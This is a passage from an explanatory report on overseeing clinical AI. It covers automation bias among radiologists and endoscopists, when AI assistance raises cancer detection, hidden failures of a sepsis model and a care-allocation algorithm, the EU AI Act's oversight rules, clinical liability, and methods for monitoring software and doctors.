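*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a laboratory analyser or heart monitor supplies data for the clinician to interpret, whereas much clinical AI supplies the interpretation. Software that marks a mammogram, for example, interprets an image the radiologist already has, and the radiologist must decide whether that interpretation is right.

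Imaging also brought in specialists to interpret it. Neurologists came to rely less on reflexes to locate brain tumours, but radiologists learned to find the tumours on CT, so the hospital still had someone who could do the job. With AI, the hospital usually expects radiologists or endoscopists to supervise software that does part of the task they used to do themselves. If their skill fades, there may be nobody else in the department who has kept it.

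The contrast is weaker for ward doctors, who often act on the radiologist's written report without studying the scan. The report is also an interpretation, and most ward doctors could not check it properly. Hospitals accept this because radiologists have trained for years, answer for their mistakes and can discuss a puzzling report. Medicine has therefore long relied on interpretations that the user can't verify, and it manages the risk mainly by training and testing the people who make them. A hospital that tested its software as thoroughly could make a similar case for relying on it.

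A bedside examination and a scan tend to fail for different reasons, so a disagreement between them is informative. But a radiologist and software that study the same mammogram share its limits, and both will miss a cancer that dense tissue hides completely. A doctor who wants independent evidence has to get it elsewhere, often from the patient.

The best precedent for overseeing clinical AI is the period when cardiologists used physical examination to check ultrasound. If DeMaria is right that this practice lapsed because examination skills declined, hospitals should not expect a check to last when it depends on a skill doctors rarely need for anything else.

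### When assistance raises the number of cancers found

Some simple arithmetic shows how good software has to be before its help outweighs the cancers that readers overlook because of it. Let *a* be the share of cancers the software marks, *c1* the share of marked cancers the reader accepts as suspicious, and *c0* the share of unmarked cancers the reader finds. Then:

team sensitivity = a × c1 + (1 − a) × c0

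Of the cancers the software missed, the British mammogram readers found 71% when they read alone and 39% when they had its prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompts raise detection of the cancers the software does mark from 80% to 90%. Assistance then gains 10 percentage points on marked cancers and loses 32 on unmarked ones. If *a* is the share of cancers the software marks, the gain and loss balance when 10 × *a* = 32 × (1 − *a*), or when *a* is about 76%.

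| Share of cancers the software marks | Found without assistance | Found with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| 76% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 79.1% | 84.9% |

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the marks raised detection by only five points, the software would have to mark about 86% of cancers to be worth using. If readers lost only ten points on unmarked cancers, marking 50% would be enough. The 32-point loss comes from ten readers and 14 cancers, in a test with far more software errors than a clinic would see, so the loss in practice could well be smaller. The Swedish trial found more cancers with AI, which suggests that good software can meet the threshold, although the trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram.

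By the same formula, the benefit of training readers to find what the software misses depends on how much it misses. If the software marks 60% of cancers, raising *c0* by ten points raises total detection by four points. If it marks 95%, the same improvement adds half a point, though the reader must still search every image in full. Better software makes unaided vigilance less valuable, as long as the software stays accurate. If an update or a new mammography machine reduced its accuracy, that vigilance would matter more again, and the hospital might not notice the drop for some time.

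With very good software, the reader may lower sensitivity. If the software marked 90% of cancers, a programme that called back every woman it marked would find 90% of them. In the illustration, the reader and software together find only 84.9%, because the reader wrongly dismisses some marked cancers and finds few of the others. The reader adds sensitivity only if the software marks fewer than about 80% of cancers. But the formula does not account for the many healthy women the software also marks, and much of the reader's value lies in deciding which of them do not need more tests.

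### Failures hidden from individual clinicians

The arithmetic depends on knowing how many cases the software catches. Hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model, the inaccurate warning model mentioned earlier, did not know this. The American company Epic supplied the model with its electronic records system.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, published in 2021, found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

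At the alert threshold the researchers used, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83%, and 12% of alerts were correct, which implies that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged about 22 of those and missed 44, and it would have raised about 159 false alarms among the other stays.

A doctor could dismiss a false alarm after examining the patient. The 44 missed cases were harder to notice because they were scattered across wards and looked like ordinary late diagnoses. If a doctor treated three patients with sepsis in a month and the model flagged only one, the doctor could not tell whether the model was poor or the result was bad luck, because even a model that caught 80% of cases would do that badly about one month in ten. Better diagnostic skill would have helped the doctor's own patients without revealing how poor the model was.

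Epic has since revised the model, so the 2021 figures don't describe the version hospitals use now. Testing of clinical AI in real use still seems uncommon. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a review of decision software for high-risk pregnancies, which found that most evaluations used past records and few measured the effect on patients.

An American algorithm that selected patients for extra care had a different hidden fault. It used past spending on a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave them lower priority. When researchers examined the records of 49,618 patients and simulated a version based on illness instead of spending, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have detected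 the fault, because it appeared only when someone compared the scores of many patients.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected performance
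- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 mostly covers what the developer must make possible. It does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors or can do the task with the system off. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. For an endoscopist, competence could reasonably include finding polyps that the software has not marked, but the law does not specify this.

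Physicians trained in AI literacy often followed planted errors, so making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it can cause the bias. For instance, a developer can warn radiologists not to rely on the software's marks, but cannot stop a hospital from giving them too little time to search the rest of the image.

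The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Medical AI has no equivalent rule. Breast screening in Europe has normally used two readers, but the Swedish approach uses AI to reduce this to one for most women.

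None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices are still classed as high-risk. Systems on the market before 2 August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which presumably covers the software in many public hospitals. A private clinic could apparently keep using an older, unchanged system after that.

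The same regulation weakened the duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now only have to take measures to support its development. This may make little difference to patients, since there is no good evidence that literacy courses make doctors better at catching errors.

### Liability for following or rejecting AI

Malpractice law generally judges doctors by the customary standard of care, and AI is not yet part of that standard in most of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, drawing on an analysis by three American legal scholars, describes how a doctor may therefore be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one.

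English courts use two tests for clinical negligence. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Under *Bolitho*, the court can reject those doctors' opinion if it has no logical basis. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advised in September 2026 that these tests still apply to care involving AI, but that no court had yet clarified how. It expects patients to sue the hospital far more often than the developer.

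In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, similarly concluded that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that hospital trusts have a duty of care they cannot delegate, so a trust could not escape responsibility by blaming its software supplier. The taskforce's statement also covers possible liability for failing to use AI, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*. If AI becomes the normal way to read mammograms, a hospital that switches it off to preserve staff skills may have to justify that decision in court.

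Claims and complaints involving clinical AI have only just begun. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who writes that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, cites *Health Service Journal* figures showing that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The Council investigated two of the 2025 complaints and closed the rest at an early stage. These numbers are a poor measure of how often AI harms patients, because patients may not know that anyone used it.

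NHS Resolution advises clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision, "as with any other test or result". A doctor who doubts a blood potassium result usually asks whether the figure fits the patient and orders another sample if it does not, rather than repeating the chemistry. Checking AI results this way is feasible on a busy ward and will catch an implausible diagnosis, but not a cancer that the software failed to mark.

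Record-keeping rules may also influence what doctors do. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence AI in patient care* (2026) tells doctors to record when AI has influenced a decision. They must also give their reasons if they reject a recommendation and the rejection has significant implications for the patient. A doctor who accepts the same recommendation in the usual course of practice apparently need not explain why, so accepting it takes less work. Sokol's advice is more balanced, because he wants doctors to justify both accepting and rejecting a recommendation, with reasons other than that the software produced it.

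Doctors' organisations object to carrying the risk alone. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports the Medical Protection Society's view that doctors should not automatically be liable when a tool someone else developed or installed contributes to harm. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that in September 2026 Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that contracts between manufacturers and hospitals set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry the full burden. Sharing responsibility seems fair for faults like those in the sepsis model, which no individual doctor could have found.

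### Keeping skills, moving them or letting AI act alone

The usual argument for preserving doctors' unaided skill is that systems fail and someone has to find what the software misses. This argument is stronger in colonoscopy, where no second test is likely to reveal a missed polyp soon, than in settings where another test would expose the error within hours. Sessions with the AI turned off might help preserve the skill, but nobody has shown that they do.

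Van de Sande and colleagues, who suggested that the Polish endoscopists had redirected their attention, would let some skills shift. Where robust evidence shows that AI improves outcomes or efficiency, they want hospitals to decide which tasks it can take over. Doctors would then need both basic vigilance without AI and good judgement about when to trust it. In practice this is close to the first position, since doctors would still have to keep a minimum of unaided skill. That minimum would be difficult to set, and van de Sande and colleagues do not suggest a figure.

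Surgery offers an encouraging example of a skill that became less necessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening it. But this was because the new methods improved, and surgeons could not have been sure in advance that they would. Chehade also gives no figures on patients who had complications in the meantime.

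Some unaided skills may lose their value because medicine changes. Germenis argues that doctors learn to recognise diseases as fairly stable categories, while newer methods sort patients by molecular features or calculated risk. A doctor can keep every bedside skill and still be unable to check such a grouping. For example, a patient whom an algorithm places in a high-risk group may have no symptoms or signs. Practising with the AI off would not help with this. The doctor would need to know how researchers defined the group and whether treatment has been shown to help its members.

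The remaining option is to remove the doctor from the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels at the back of the eye, without a specialist reading the images. Among 900 people, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. It missed about 13 of every 100 people with the disease it screened for. That may be a good result where people would otherwise not be screened, but a poor one where a specialist would have examined everyone.

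Autonomous software is most attractive where doctors are scarce. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, mentions systems that report normal chest X-rays on their own as a possible answer to shortages. A hospital that adopts such a system no longer has anyone overseeing individual cases, which removes the problem of inattentive overseers but also the person who might have noticed something odd. The hospital therefore needs strong evidence that the software works on its patients, and a way to find out if that changes.

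### Checking a system that outperforms doctors

Oversight is hardest to define when the software is much better than the person checking it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and the company published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

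An earlier comparison was less fair to the doctors. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases. The 21 physicians in that test got 19.9% right, but they could not use textbooks or search engines or consult colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Access to references may explain part of the improvement from 19.9% to 36%, but a large gap remains. The physicians were also generalists, and a specialist in the relevant disease would probably have done better.

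On the hard cases, the system alone would be right about 53% of the time and a physician alone about 6%. If their errors were unrelated, the system would be the correct one in nine out of ten hard cases where only one of them was right, and in about four out of five such emergency cases. A physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would lose most of its benefit. Their errors are unlikely to be completely unrelated, since some cases are hard for everyone, but the system would still usually be the better guess.

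The physician's judgement is still useful, but a check should examine why the physician disagrees. The physician may have information the system lacks, such as a symptom nobody entered or the fact that a test result belongs to another patient, and a disagreement based on such evidence is worth pursuing. A general feeling that the diagnosis is wrong should count for much less on a type of case where the physician is right only a third of the time. Either way, the physician can often order a test that would distinguish the two diagnoses before starting a risky treatment.

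The physical examination could therefore matter more for supplying information to the system than for outperforming it at diagnosis. In a simulated case, the findings are already on file and the system only has to retrieve them. On a ward, someone has to find the tender spot or notice the rash, and if a doctor records a normal abdomen without touching it, the system cannot detect the omission. A hospital that uses such a system may need doctors who can examine patients reliably, even if it no longer needs them to work out the rarest diagnoses alone.

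### Ways to monitor the software and its overseers

No single check detects every kind of failure described above.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician checks each output | An output that conflicts with other evidence about the patient | Missing prompts and plausible errors |
| Audits of unaided performance | A loss of skill | Whether doctors use their skill when the software is on |
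| Override rates | Doctors who almost never, or almost always, reject the software's advice | Whether they were right to reject it |
| Population-level monitoring | Poor accuracy, unequal accuracy between groups, and changes over time | Errors in time to help the patients affected |

*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes studying override rates and audits of unaided performance as safety measures, but warns that neither is ready for use as a standard. A doctor may rarely override the software because the doctor is inattentive or because the software is excellent, and may override it often out of vigilance or because of fatigue from constant alerts. Suppose the software is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and two doctors each override it 20 times. If one rejects only the 20 errors and the other rejects 20 correct outputs, the first gets every case right and the second gets 40 wrong. Their override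 rates are identical, so a hospital would have to follow up the cases to tell the doctors apart.

Audits of unaided performance measure skill more directly, but they share two weaknesses with sessions where the AI is turned off. A radiologist who does well may still be less careful once the software is back on, and real patients may lose the benefit of the software during the audit. Nobody yet knows how often hospitals should run these audits or how large a drop in performance should worry them.

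Population-level monitoring would have revealed the sepsis model's poor performance fairly quickly. A hospital with 10,000 stays a year and the same rate of sepsis would have about 660 cases to review. Staff could list every patient diagnosed with sepsis and count how many the model had flagged in time. The hospital could do this before switching the alerts on, by running the model silently and comparing its scores with patients' outcomes. The same approach is slower for breast screening because a missed cancer may not appear for two years.

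*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises a British national commission's proposals, which include monitoring medical AI throughout its working life instead of relying on a single approval. New models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and gain fuller authorisation once they had performed well in practice. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government will accept all 44 recommendations. How much the changes help will depend on whether hospitals have the staff and records to do the monitoring, which the head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, called "the real test".

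Monitoring patient outcomes would not show whether a doctor catches the software's errors. A hospital could test this by adding a few stored mammograms to a radiologist's normal work, each with a known cancer that the software had missed. Radiologists would agree to the testing in advance but would not know which images were tests. The test would measure how well they search while the software is running, without putting any patient at risk. The hospital would need to pool results from many radiologists over months, because each one could not realistically be given enough test images to be judged individually.
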